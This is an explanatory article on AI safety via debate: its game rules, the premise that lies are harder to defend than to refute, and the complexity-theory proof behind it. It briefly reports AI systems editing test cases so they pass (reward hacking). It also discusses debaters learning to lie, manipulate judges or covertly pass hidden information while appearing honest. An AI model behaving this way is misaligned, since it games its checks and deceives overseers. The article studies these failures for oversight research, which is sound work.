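# Is truth easier to defend than falsehood? The premise behind AI safety via debate

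## Debate as a way to oversee AI, and the claim it rests on

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers human supervisors cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue over the answer, a person reads the argument and picks a winner, and training reinforces whatever behaviour won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

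Debate addresses a problem with training AI systems by reward. A supervisor scores an output, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more common. This works only as well as the supervisor can tell good outputs from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much the supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and the system learns by imitation. Other tasks are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, and Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. In the hardest tasks, a person can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one, because the answer is too complicated to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to notice. A developer could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be hard to judge and may have flaws of their own. In a debate, the systems keep answering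 each other's objections until the remaining dispute is small enough for the person to settle.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe it as the question of whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even when the overseer cannot reproduce that system's reasoning. Milder forms of this problem already exist. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering often edit the test cases so that they always pass, instead of solving the actual problem. A reward that depends only on the tests reinforces this cheating. Many other tasks have no tests, because people can describe what they want only loosely, so a human has to judge the output. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues,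 in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, present debate as one proposed remedy, in which a second superhuman system points out the flaws that the human would miss. They say its success depends on assumptions that still need research.

### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has two players, the debaters, and a judge.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
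3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, which is the other's chance of losing.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as the one Irving and colleagues suggest: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nobody gives the judge the correct answer, and the agents' reward depends only on the verdict.

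Step 5 makes this a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players cannot both gain by cooperating. The game needs this rule so that each debater gains by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but thought this made matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training procedure could apply, so two debaters with a shared reward could settle on false statements that agree with each other.

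"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its running example. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply to that, Bob wins.

The debaters have left out a great deal, including beaches, prices and Alaska's summer weather. The full case for one destination over another is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge has seen a single path through it. That path is informative only because two strong opponents chose it, each looking for the other's weakest point. Two conventions keep the path short. A debater who abandons an answer loses, so Alice could not have saved herself by switching to Hawaii. A debater also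 needs to defeat only one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice watching a game of Go. The novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program finish the game and then count the score. Irving and colleagues also support the intuition with a theorem about idealised judges and debaters.

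Both debaters in this game choose their own answers, and they can both argue for the true one. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage because neither debater earns its reward specifically for fooling the judge. In experiments, however, researchers usually assign one debater to lie so they can measure how often the honest debater (the one arguing for the correct answer with claims it believes) wins.

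The debates are meant to train the system. Once it has learned, its users can stop after step 2 and take the answer. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe the winner, because the verdict is informative only if the loser was good enough to raise the relevant criticisms. Many rounds of training are supposed to produce debaters who do raise them. People don't need to judge every round, because a model trained to imitate human verdicts can judge most of them.

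The intended training method is self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Self-play had produced very strong Go and chess systems shortly before the 2018 paper. It is also useful for debate because it keeps the two sides evenly matched. A debater much stronger than its opponent might get away with lies that the opponent cannot refute.

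### The central claim and the hopes attached to it

Irving and colleagues say the usefulness of debate depends on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. The answer could vary with the kind of question being debated and how careful the judge is. The claim has remained the premise of the field, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) calls it the fundamental assumption of the technique, although the original sentence is loose enough to cover several different claims.

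If it is true, Irving and colleagues write, "we can hope for a few other claims", and they list three.

The first concerns what the best play looks like. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The hope is that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, searching for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. This needs to hold in every equilibrium because training could settle on a dishonest one if any existed.

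The second hope is that training can come close to an honest equilibrium and stay there. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps towards higher reward, and some version of it with self-play would have to achieve this. Irving and colleagues describe how training might instead drift away from honesty. Once both debaters have learned to be honest, they might forget how to answer lies because they have none to practise on. One of them could then drift back into lying and win for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theoretical reason to expect self-play to converge stably, only of games in which it had worked.

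The third is that a system trained through debate is roughly as strong as one trained with no safety measures. This matters partly because developers would have a reason to use something else if debate produced noticeably weaker systems. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post published alongside the proposal, concedes that systems trained to debate use more computation than systems trained to give an answer directly, and so might lose out to less safe methods that use less computation.

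None of the three follows from the central claim alone. Even if a skilled player could easily refute a lie, gradient descent could fail to produce such a player.

### Cat or dog

To make the central claim plausible, Irving and colleagues describe a game for three people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One debater argues for the correct animal and the other has to argue for the wrong one. They can say anything they like. They can also draw rectangles on the picture, which appear to the judge on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel of the photograph during the game, and these pixels are the only part of the debate that cannot be false.

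Suppose the picture shows a cat, Alice says so, and Bob says it is a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot agree that it is a cat's eye, and he would be unwise to deny that the spot is green, since Alice could reveal the pixel and win. So he explains the green spot by saying that the dog is playing in grass and the spot is a blade of it.

This second lie commits him to more than the first. Grass does not come in isolated dots, so Alice replies that if this were grass, there would be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle that she marks. Bob can now claim that there is green there, which revealing a pixel could disprove, or he can invent a reason why a blade of grass should stop short. That reason will have consequences for some neighbouring part of the picture. Alice has an easier job because everything she says describes the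 same photograph, so her statements fit together without any effort. Bob has to describe a photograph that does not exist and make it match the real one wherever Alice might look. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Bob has no plausible way to explain the disagreement away. Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

Irving and colleagues argue that a limit of one revealed pixel hardly constrains the honest side, because the threat of revealing a pixel is usually enough. Alice can simply state the colour of a pixel. If she is lying, Bob can win immediately by revealing it, so if he doesn't, he in effect admits that she told the truth. The judge can therefore collect a long list of reliable facts while seeing almost none of the image.

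Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give a second game, about a picture of a puppy with long floppy ears. The honest debater marks an ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest debater replies that part of the cat's head should then be visible in a spot where there is only brick. The liar answers that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater says there would then be an edge where the bricks cross in front of the animal, and marks a rectangle there that is all one colour. The liar resigns without any pixel having been revealed in the transcript.

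These games are thin evidence. Irving and colleagues had played only informally and left proper experiments with people for later. The one experiment they reported used a small image classifier as the judge. They found that lying was extremely difficult among players who knew the game. OpenAI's post likewise reports that the honest side tended to win, even though the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to be fair to the liar.

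Irving and Askell point out that a judge can ruin the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player does this easily, while the liar struggles. This test relies on people's difficulty lying under time pressure, and an AI system that could instantly compose a consistent false picture might show no such difficulty. Irving and Askell therefore say it is hard to know whether the honest side's record is a real result or an artifact that would disappear with AI debaters. The game also favors honesty because any dispute about a photograph can be settled by checking a pixel, and few questions about medicine or policy can be settled so directly.

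### The older idea of a free contest

The belief that truth does well in open argument is much older than AI. In *Areopagitica* (1644), written against the licensing of books, John Milton imagined Truth and Falsehood grappling and asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument". Both were writing about public discussion across a whole society, which has no appointed judge or time limit, and where speakers can keep their audience even after losing the argument.

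The debate game has a fixed question, a judge who must decide, and a reward for the winner. Its designers can change the rules when they find that liars are winning. Barnes told Filan that she had once thought debate unpromising because political debate is so dismal, but had come to give that comparison less weight because people have hardly tried to design debates for truthfulness. Some rules are possible only with AI debaters. For example, a judge can save a copy of a debater from early in the debate and question it later. The copy does not know what the debater has said since, so the judge can catch the debater changing its story.

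But the reward also makes it matter more whether the claim is true. Unlike Milton's Falsehood, an AI debater plays millions of practice games against a copy of itself, and every win makes the winning move more likely next time. This training pushes debaters towards whatever convinces the particular judge, which is useful if lies are harder to sustain than to refute, because the truth is then what convinces, but otherwise produces skilled liars. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's abilities and flaws. Strong judges would end up better informed than they could be alone, while weak judges would have their biases magnified, so that the best available strategy might be "quite malicious". They suspect that a threshold of judging ability separates the two cases, though they call this only an intuition, and they did not know which side of it people fall on.

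Irving and colleagues were worried about debaters lying successfully, not about debates that end with an honest admission that the question is too hard. A supervisor would have little chance of noticing a successful lie, because supervisors turn to debate for questions whose answers they can't check. The debates would still produce verdicts and the arguments would grow more persuasive, but the supervisor would be rewarding the better liar each time it won.

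## Five claims that share one sentence

"Truth is easier to defend than falsehood" can mean that honest speakers are more convincing, or that liars lose arguments when someone answers them. It can also mean that honesty is the best strategy in the debate game, that an honest debater has enough computing power to carry out this strategy, or that training produces honest debaters. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

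### Defining the claims

The *persuasion advantage* is the claim that a lone speaker convinces a listener more easily of a truth than of a falsehood. Listeners can compare what they hear with what they already know, and may be able to ask questions, but no opponent tells them which statements to doubt. Researchers can test the claim with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, true in some sessions and false in others. If judges accept the false answers at least as often as the true ones, the claim is wrong for those advisers, judges and questions.

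The *refutation advantage* is the claim that, with an opponent present, lying successfully is harder than refuting the lie. Irving and colleagues made this claim in their original sentence. Each debater can direct the judge to a weak point in the other's case, so the judge has to check only the statement in dispute, such as one about the colour of a pixel. If liars won at least half of their debates against equally able honest opponents, that would be evidence against the claim.

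A debater can lie in an objection as well as in an answer, so the refutation advantage has to hold for objections, replies to objections, and so on. Otherwise, a liar who could not defend a false answer might still win by raising false doubts about the true one. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay about why debate might work, explicitly assumes that bad "defeaters" (explanations of why a proposal is bad) have defeaters of their own.

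In an *honest equilibrium*, each debater's best strategy is to be honest. The claim that debate has such an equilibrium covers every strategy open to the debaters, including lies that nobody has thought of yet. If two equally able debaters choose their own answers and are both honest, each wins half the time. Neither gains by switching to a lie unless that lie beats the other's honest strategy more than half the time. A single such lie refutes the claim for that question, and even a long run of honest victories doesn't prove the claim, because liars may not have found one yet. The judge must also be able to decide the last small step to which the debaters reduce their dispute. Otherwise, a liar can steer the debate towards a step that the judge gets wrong.

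An *efficient honest strategy* is a way for the honest debater to win without using far more computation than it takes to find the answer. In the strictest version, the honest debater must do this against an opponent with unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also limits the judge, who may consult human judgment only a few times, however long the disputed computation is. To refute the claim that such a strategy exists for a class of questions, a researcher would have to show that an honest debater can know the right answer, know that the opponent's argument is wrong, and still lack the computation to find the mistake.

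*Learnability* is the claim that practical training reaches honest play and stays near it. The debaters are successive versions of a model, each debating a copy of itself. The judge is usually another model trained to imitate human verdicts, and it can check no more than its training allows. It makes the same mistakes across debates, so the debaters have many chances to find them. Evidence against learnability would be a game that has a feasible honest equilibrium but in which training produces dishonest debaters, or honest ones that later become dishonest. If the game has no honest equilibrium, dishonest debaters are not evidence of a failure to learn, because they may have learned to play the game well.

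### Persuasion without refutation, and the reverse

Neither the persuasion advantage nor the refutation advantage implies the other, though they are easy to confuse because both seem to mean that truth is convincing. This table illustrates the difference with made-up numbers. In the example, a speaker makes claims to a judge, who accepts or rejects each one. An opponent then objects to every accepted claim, and some of the objections change the judge's mind.

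| Invented case | Accepted when unopposed | Share of accepted claims that objections destroy | Still accepted after objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true claims | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| A, false claims | 70% | 80% | 14% |
| B, true claims | 80% | 60% | 32% |
| B, false claims | 60% | 30% | 42% |

In case A, a lone liar does better than a lone honest speaker, so truth has no persuasion advantage. But the opponent refutes four in five of the lies that the judge had believed, so the judge ends up believing 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% of all false claims, compared with 48% of the true ones. Claims like "go to Bali" might follow this pattern, since they sound attractive until someone mentions the passport.

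Case B has a persuasion advantage but no refutation advantage. When nobody argues back, people believe true claims more readily than false ones. But an opponent's objections defeat most of the true claims and fewer than a third of the false ones. This could happen if the true claims rest on technical work that is easy to cast doubt on, while the false claims rest on arguments whose flaws are hard to find.

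The cases also differ in whether the opponent's objections help the judge. If the judge hears equal numbers of true and false claims, objections in case A raise the share of accepted claims that are true from 46% to 77%. In case B, they lower it from 57% to 43%, so the judge would have done better without them.

More generally, a judge accepts a share *a* of claims when no one opposes them, and objections defeat a share *d* of those accepted claims. The subscripts T and F mark true and false claims. After objections, the judge still accepts a larger share of true claims than of false ones when *a*<sub>T</sub>(1 − *d*<sub>T</sub>) is greater than *a*<sub>F</sub>(1 − *d*<sub>F</sub>). An experiment with lone speakers measures *a*<sub>T</sub> and *a*<sub>F</sub>, which don't constrain *d*<sub>T</sub> or *d*<sub>F</sub>.

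The example allows only one round of objections. In a longer debate, the honest speaker could answer the false objections that do so much damage in case B. That would save the true claims only if false objections are easy to refute, so the outcome would still depend on the refutation advantage.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges became more accurate after reading a debate but not after talking to a single adviser. This result is closer to case A than to case B, although the experiment did not measure how many true claims and how many false claims the objections destroyed.

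### Which claims support which

Honesty wins on a given question only if the refutation advantage holds for that question. If the best lie usually beats the best honest answer, a debater rewarded for winning will lie.

The advantage may well hold for some questions and fail for others. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model this mathematically. They call a debate truth-promoting if every optimal strategy leads to the true answer, and they ask which questions produce such debates. In a debate about the solution to a set of algebraic equations, it is easy to see who is right, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. In one about which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better, they say, a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

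A refutation advantage that holds on average doesn't guarantee an honest equilibrium, even on a single question. In case A, 14% of the false claims survive. If they all rely on the same trick, a debater that discovers it can use it in every debate, so it doesn't help that the other 86% fail. Irving and colleagues allowed for this in their experiment, in which an image classifier judged debates about handwritten digits. Each image had nine possible false labels. When the liar had to commit to a label in advance, the researchers tried all nine and counted the liar as the winner if any succeeded.

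The size of the advantage matters as well. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers an unusual scoring rule. A debater gains one point for convincingly defeating the other's last argument, loses two if the other then defeats its own, and may concede at any time. Suppose a debater has just heard a lie. Let *p* be the probability that its refutation convinces the judge, and *q* the probability that its opponent then defeats the refutation dishonestly. Refuting the lie is worth *p* − 2*q* points on average, so the debater should do it only if *p* is more than twice *q*. Otherwise it does better to concede, and the lie stands. The essay concludes that lying needs to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, and that the proper comparison is between the easiest lie and the hardest true refutation. The factor of two comes from this scoring rule, and a smaller advantage might be enough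 under a different one.

Catching every false statement would not guarantee a true answer. Kovařík and Carey study a simple game in which each debater reveals facts about the world, one at a time. They leave out lies, reasoning that an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then test and punish it. The true answer wins if it depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, because either debater can then reveal all of them. If it depends on more, the debate can end in a wrong answer even though both debaters have said only true things. For the judge to learn the truth, truth must have the advantage in the debaters' final answers as well as in their individual statements.

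An honest equilibrium may also be too hard for real debaters to play. The theorem in the 2018 proposal assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a flaw if there is one, but real debaters can't always do this. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that human debaters could build long arguments for false conclusions in which both sides knew there was a mistake and neither could locate it. An honest reply exists in such a case, but if neither debater can find it, lying may be the best strategy they can actually carry out.

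The implication is stronger in the other direction. If an honest debater has an efficient strategy that beats every opponent on some question, then lies on that question can be refuted and honesty is a best strategy. The existence of such a strategy is therefore the most useful of the five claims to prove about a set of debate rules. But proving it doesn't show that training will find the strategy, because the steps towards honest play may not win the next few debates.

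Some honest skills also seem harder to learn than others. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. It reports that getting the judge to adopt the correct solution after one debater had produced a flawed one looked considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. Training could therefore produce good critics, or good manipulators, well before it produces debaters who can establish the truth.

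Honest behaviour in a training run is also weak evidence for an honest equilibrium, because developers usually start with models that earlier training has already made fairly truthful. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its side. Otherwise, two such models might drift towards the same position and express it in different words. Debaters like these might stay honest for some time in a game that rewards lying because they have not yet tried lying. Honesty can last under continued training to win only if it is a winning strategy.

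Even if all five claims were true, a debater could still influence the judge in ways the supervisor did not intend. Holland and colleagues point out that there are usually many honest ways to win, because a debater can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their model, a debater uses this freedom to pass on information about a matter the judge was never asked to decide, while keeping its estimates accurate enough to win. The amount can be small in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. None of the five claims rules this out, because they concern only whether and how the honest side wins.

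### How researchers have read the sentence

The 2018 proposal separates its central claim from its hopes about equilibria and training, and it distinguishes whether near-optimal play is truthful from whether practical algorithms can find such play. It is less careful about these distinctions when it describes experiments. Irving and colleagues write that if the honest side beats "any liar" in an experiment, honesty must be the best strategy, so training that reached optimal play would make a debater honest. This holds if "any liar" means every possible liar, but an experiment with people tests only the liars who take part, so its results support a refutation advantage only against them. The last step also assumes that training reaches optimal play, which is most of the learnability claim.

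*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) interprets the 2018 hypothesis as a claim about ideal debaters, who should find it easier to refute a false statement than a true one. A debate between ordinary debaters could not easily disprove this. The paper says that honesty also depends on how judges vote. If they automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie, optimal debaters should never lie. The paper adds that a judge can't always settle whether a debater has lied, so the rule may be hard to apply in practice.

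A comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* reduces debate to two assumptions. The first is that every question can be decomposed into a tree of smaller questions that a person can check. The second is that the debaters are powerful enough to find the whole tree. The comment treats this second assumption as equivalent to assuming that training finds the game's only equilibrium. But a model could have enough computing power to find the tree without having learned in training to look for it. The comment therefore merges two separate claims, the efficient honest strategy and learnability.

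*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* takes a similar step. The paper proves that under its rules honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning a debater's best choice whatever its opponent does. It then claims that training for such equilibria is in practice much more stable than training for the weaker kind that an earlier protocol guaranteed. That is plausible, since a debater with a dominant strategy doesn't have to keep adapting to its opponent, but it is a prediction about training, which the proof does not cover.

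The clearest move from refutation to persuasion is in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Carro and colleagues state the premise of debate as a refutation advantage. To test it, they recorded which side several language models favoured on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, then had the models argue for both sides. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured, and Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the premise. But they found the same pattern in consultancy, where there is no opponent to refute anything, so that part of the evidence concerns persuasion.

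The debates in the same study come closer to testing the premise, but their questions had no agreed correct answers. A "lie" in these debates was an argument against the model's own opinion, so the results can't show whether false answers are harder to defend than true ones. Carro and colleagues define it this way because a debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one, and experiments that assign sides from an answer key would miss this. This is a good objection, so a test of the premise should record both whether an answer is correct and whether the debater believes it.

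Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two versions of the sentence for one mathematical requirement. In their paper, they require that the honest debater can win within a limited time against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and they say this formalises the idea that it should be "easier to tell the truth than to lie". In slides for a talk on the same work, they put the requirement that honesty defeat any dishonest strategy under the heading that it should be harder to lie than to refute a lie. The requirement is stricter than either version of the sentence. Lying could be harder than refuting a lie and still occasionally succeed against a good opponent, but their definition sets a minimum for how often the honest debater wins against every possible opponent.

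The slides are otherwise a good example of keeping the claims apart. They list four challenges for the 2018 theory:

1. Human judgment is noisy, so the theory has to allow for judges who don't always give the same answer.
2. Human judgment is expensive, so the theory has to count how often a debate calls on it.
3. Debaters do not have unlimited computing power, so the honest strategy has to be efficient to compute.
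4. It should be harder to lie than to refute a lie, so the honest strategy has to defeat any dishonest one.

Challenges 1 and 2 are about the judge. Challenge 3 requires an efficient honest strategy, and challenge 4 requires a strong form of the refutation advantage. A set of rules could meet either of these requirements and fail the other, for instance if honesty always won but only after an impossibly long search. The list omits persuasion by a lone speaker, since the theory always includes an opponent. It also omits learnability, and the slides leave experiments with language models to future work.

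*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about such experiments, distinguishes judging from training. At the time of the talk, the experiments had shown that debate could sometimes help a supervisor judge more accurately. The goal was to use those judgments to train more truthful models, and the talk described the field as still quite far from that goal.

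## The proof that a lie can be traced to one false step

The mathematical case for debate rests on a theorem in the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, gave the debaters unlimited computing power, and asked which questions the program could settle from their arguments. The theorem is stated in terms of computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory solving them takes.

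### P, NP and PSPACE

In complexity theory, a "problem" is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this number prime?" for every possible number. Complexity theorists study how quickly the work grows with *n*, the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If the number of steps grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the algorithm takes exponential time and soon becomes too slow to use. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

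P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as testing whether a number is prime.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. For example, filling in a large sudoku grid may be very hard, but anyone can check a completed one. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve the problem doesn't need the proof. Most theorists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many people regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

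PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse memory, so it can do a very long calculation with a small amount. For example, to count the primes among all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, a computer can test the numbers one at a time and keep only the running total. This needs little memory but about 10<sup>30</sup> tests. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is also in PSPACE, because a computer can explore the possible games one by one. PSPACE contains all of NP, since a computer can try every possible proof in turn. Researchers widely suspect that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but they haven't even proved that it is larger than P.

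### What each round of debate adds

The judge, *H*, is a program that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". If *H* answers a question *q* without help, it can only solve problems in P.

Suppose Alice wants the judge to say yes and can make one statement, *x*. She succeeds if there is some *x* that makes the judge accept. Logicians write this as ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), where ∃ means "there is". This is exactly NP, with Alice's statement as the proof. Finding it may take Alice a very long time, but the judge only has to check it.

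Bob, who wants the judge to say no, then replies with a statement *y*. Alice now needs an *x* that makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies, which is written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for every". In the holiday debate, suppose the judge can compare any two destinations but can't go through them all. Alice may have no short proof that nowhere is better than Alaska. But if somewhere is better, Bob can name it, so Alice can win only by starting with the best destination.

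Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula:

| Statements in the debate | The answer is yes when | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Three | ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*) | Σ₃P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

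Σ₂P and Σ₃P are levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Irving and colleagues compare P to tasks a supervisor can demonstrate, and NP to tasks a supervisor can't demonstrate but can recognise when done well. They hope debate can extend supervision to the classes further down the table.

Their theorem concerns the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, they write, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the correct answer. The two-sentence proof uses a standard textbook result that every PSPACE problem has an alternating formula like the one in the last row, with an *H* that runs in polynomial time. The formula also describes a debate. If the answer is yes, Alice has a winning move whatever Bob replies, and if it is no, Bob has a winning reply to whatever Alice says.

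### The older result underneath

Most of the mathematics was decades old. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied an imaginary computer that can split its calculation into branches. It accepts at an "existential" branch if at least one continuation accepts, and at a "universal" branch only if all of them do. They proved that this machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory. They also pointed out that the idea suits questions about winning strategies in games. In a debate, Alice makes the existential choices and Bob the universal ones.

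Their proof works by repeatedly cutting a calculation in half. Suppose an ordinary machine has *s* units of memory. The memory can hold at most *c*<sup>*s*</sup> different patterns, for some constant *c*, so if the machine can reach a "yes" at all, it can do so within about that many steps. To check that it gets from one state to another in *k* steps, the branching machine guesses the state halfway through, then checks that the original machine gets from the start to the midpoint in *k*/2 steps and from the midpoint to the end in another *k*/2. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps are left. The number of rounds of splitting is proportional to *s*, even though the calculation may be exponentially long. Each round takes time proportional to *s*, because the machine has to write down a state, so the total time is proportional to *s*².

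Chandra and colleagues also proved the converse. An ordinary computer can find the branching machine's answer by exploring one path at a time, storing only the current path. Debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can therefore settle PSPACE problems but nothing harder.

### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving method with a debate about how many primes lie below some very large number. The same debate is easy to follow for the numbers from 1 to 16, which include six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven.

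Whenever Bob challenges a count, Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to the challenged count. Bob then picks a half he says is wrong, and Alice has to defend her count for it. When only one number is left, the judge tests whether it is prime.

| Challenge | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob picks |
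|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

After four challenges, Alice is defending the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, gets 5, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has settled the debate with four additions and one division, without learning how many primes there are.

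Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else. If she had claimed five primes in 1–8 and two in 9–16, Bob would have picked 1–8, and she might have ended up claiming that 8 is prime. She could also have claimed three in the lower half and four in the upper half, but both counts would have been wrong and Bob could have challenged either. If her two counts had not added up to seven, the judge would have noticed immediately.

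Alice can't avoid being caught, because her counts have to add up. She claims a count *c* for a range and counts *c*₁ and *c*₂ for its halves, and the judge checks that *c* = *c*₁ + *c*₂. The true counts add up in the same way, so if *c*₁ and *c*₂ were both correct, *c* would be correct too. So if *c* is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob can pick that half. The same argument then applies to that half, and so on down to a single number.

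This is why the judge needs to follow only one path through the argument. Alice's full case would contain 31 counts, with one for the whole range, two for its halves, and so on down to sixteen for the individual numbers. The debate includes nine of them, and the judge tests one. A single false count at the bottom is enough to defeat the total at the top, so Bob doesn't have to show how much of the case is wrong.

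The rules also protect an honest Alice from false objections. Suppose she correctly says six, and Bob challenges her anyway. She gives true counts for both halves, so whichever half he picks, she is again defending something true. If he follows the same path as before, he ends up disputing her statement that 15 is not prime, and loses. But she has to get every count right. If she split the six into five and one, the total would still be correct but the parts would be false, and Bob would win.

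Each time the range doubles, the debate needs one more challenge. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, 100 challenges are enough, although the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2<sup>50</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. The debaters have to do the counting, while the judge only adds pairs of counts and tests one number at the end.

The same approach works for any calculation in which each step follows from the one before. Alice states the result and the situation at the halfway point. If the result is wrong, either her midpoint is wrong or the second half doesn't lead from it to the result, and Bob picks the faulty half. Repeating this narrows a dispute about a million steps to a single step in 20 challenges. Irving and colleagues conclude that this method can turn even an argument that seems to need a long chain of steps into a short debate.

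The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage in which Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would perform on the finished transcript, one elementary operation at a time. Bob then points to an operation he says is wrong. The judge reads the location Bob gives, the disputed result, and its two inputs. For a calculation of *m* operations, this is at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. For PSPACE problems, the amount the judge reads therefore grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

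Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge must read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. That is close to the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit of the input. Their upper bound can be higher because it depends on the length of the judge's original calculation. If that calculation took *n*³ operations, the bound would still be only about 63 bits.

### The conditions behind the theorem

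The theorem allows whoever sets up the debate to choose a judge to suit the problem. For counting primes, the right judge is a program that can add and test whether a number is prime. In AI oversight, the judge is a person, or a model trained to imitate one, and nobody can pick a different kind of person for each question. When the judge is fixed, optimal play still produces an answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the answer is true. The proof needs a judge who makes no errors on the final step. If the judge wrongly believed 15 was prime, Alice could have won with her count of seven.

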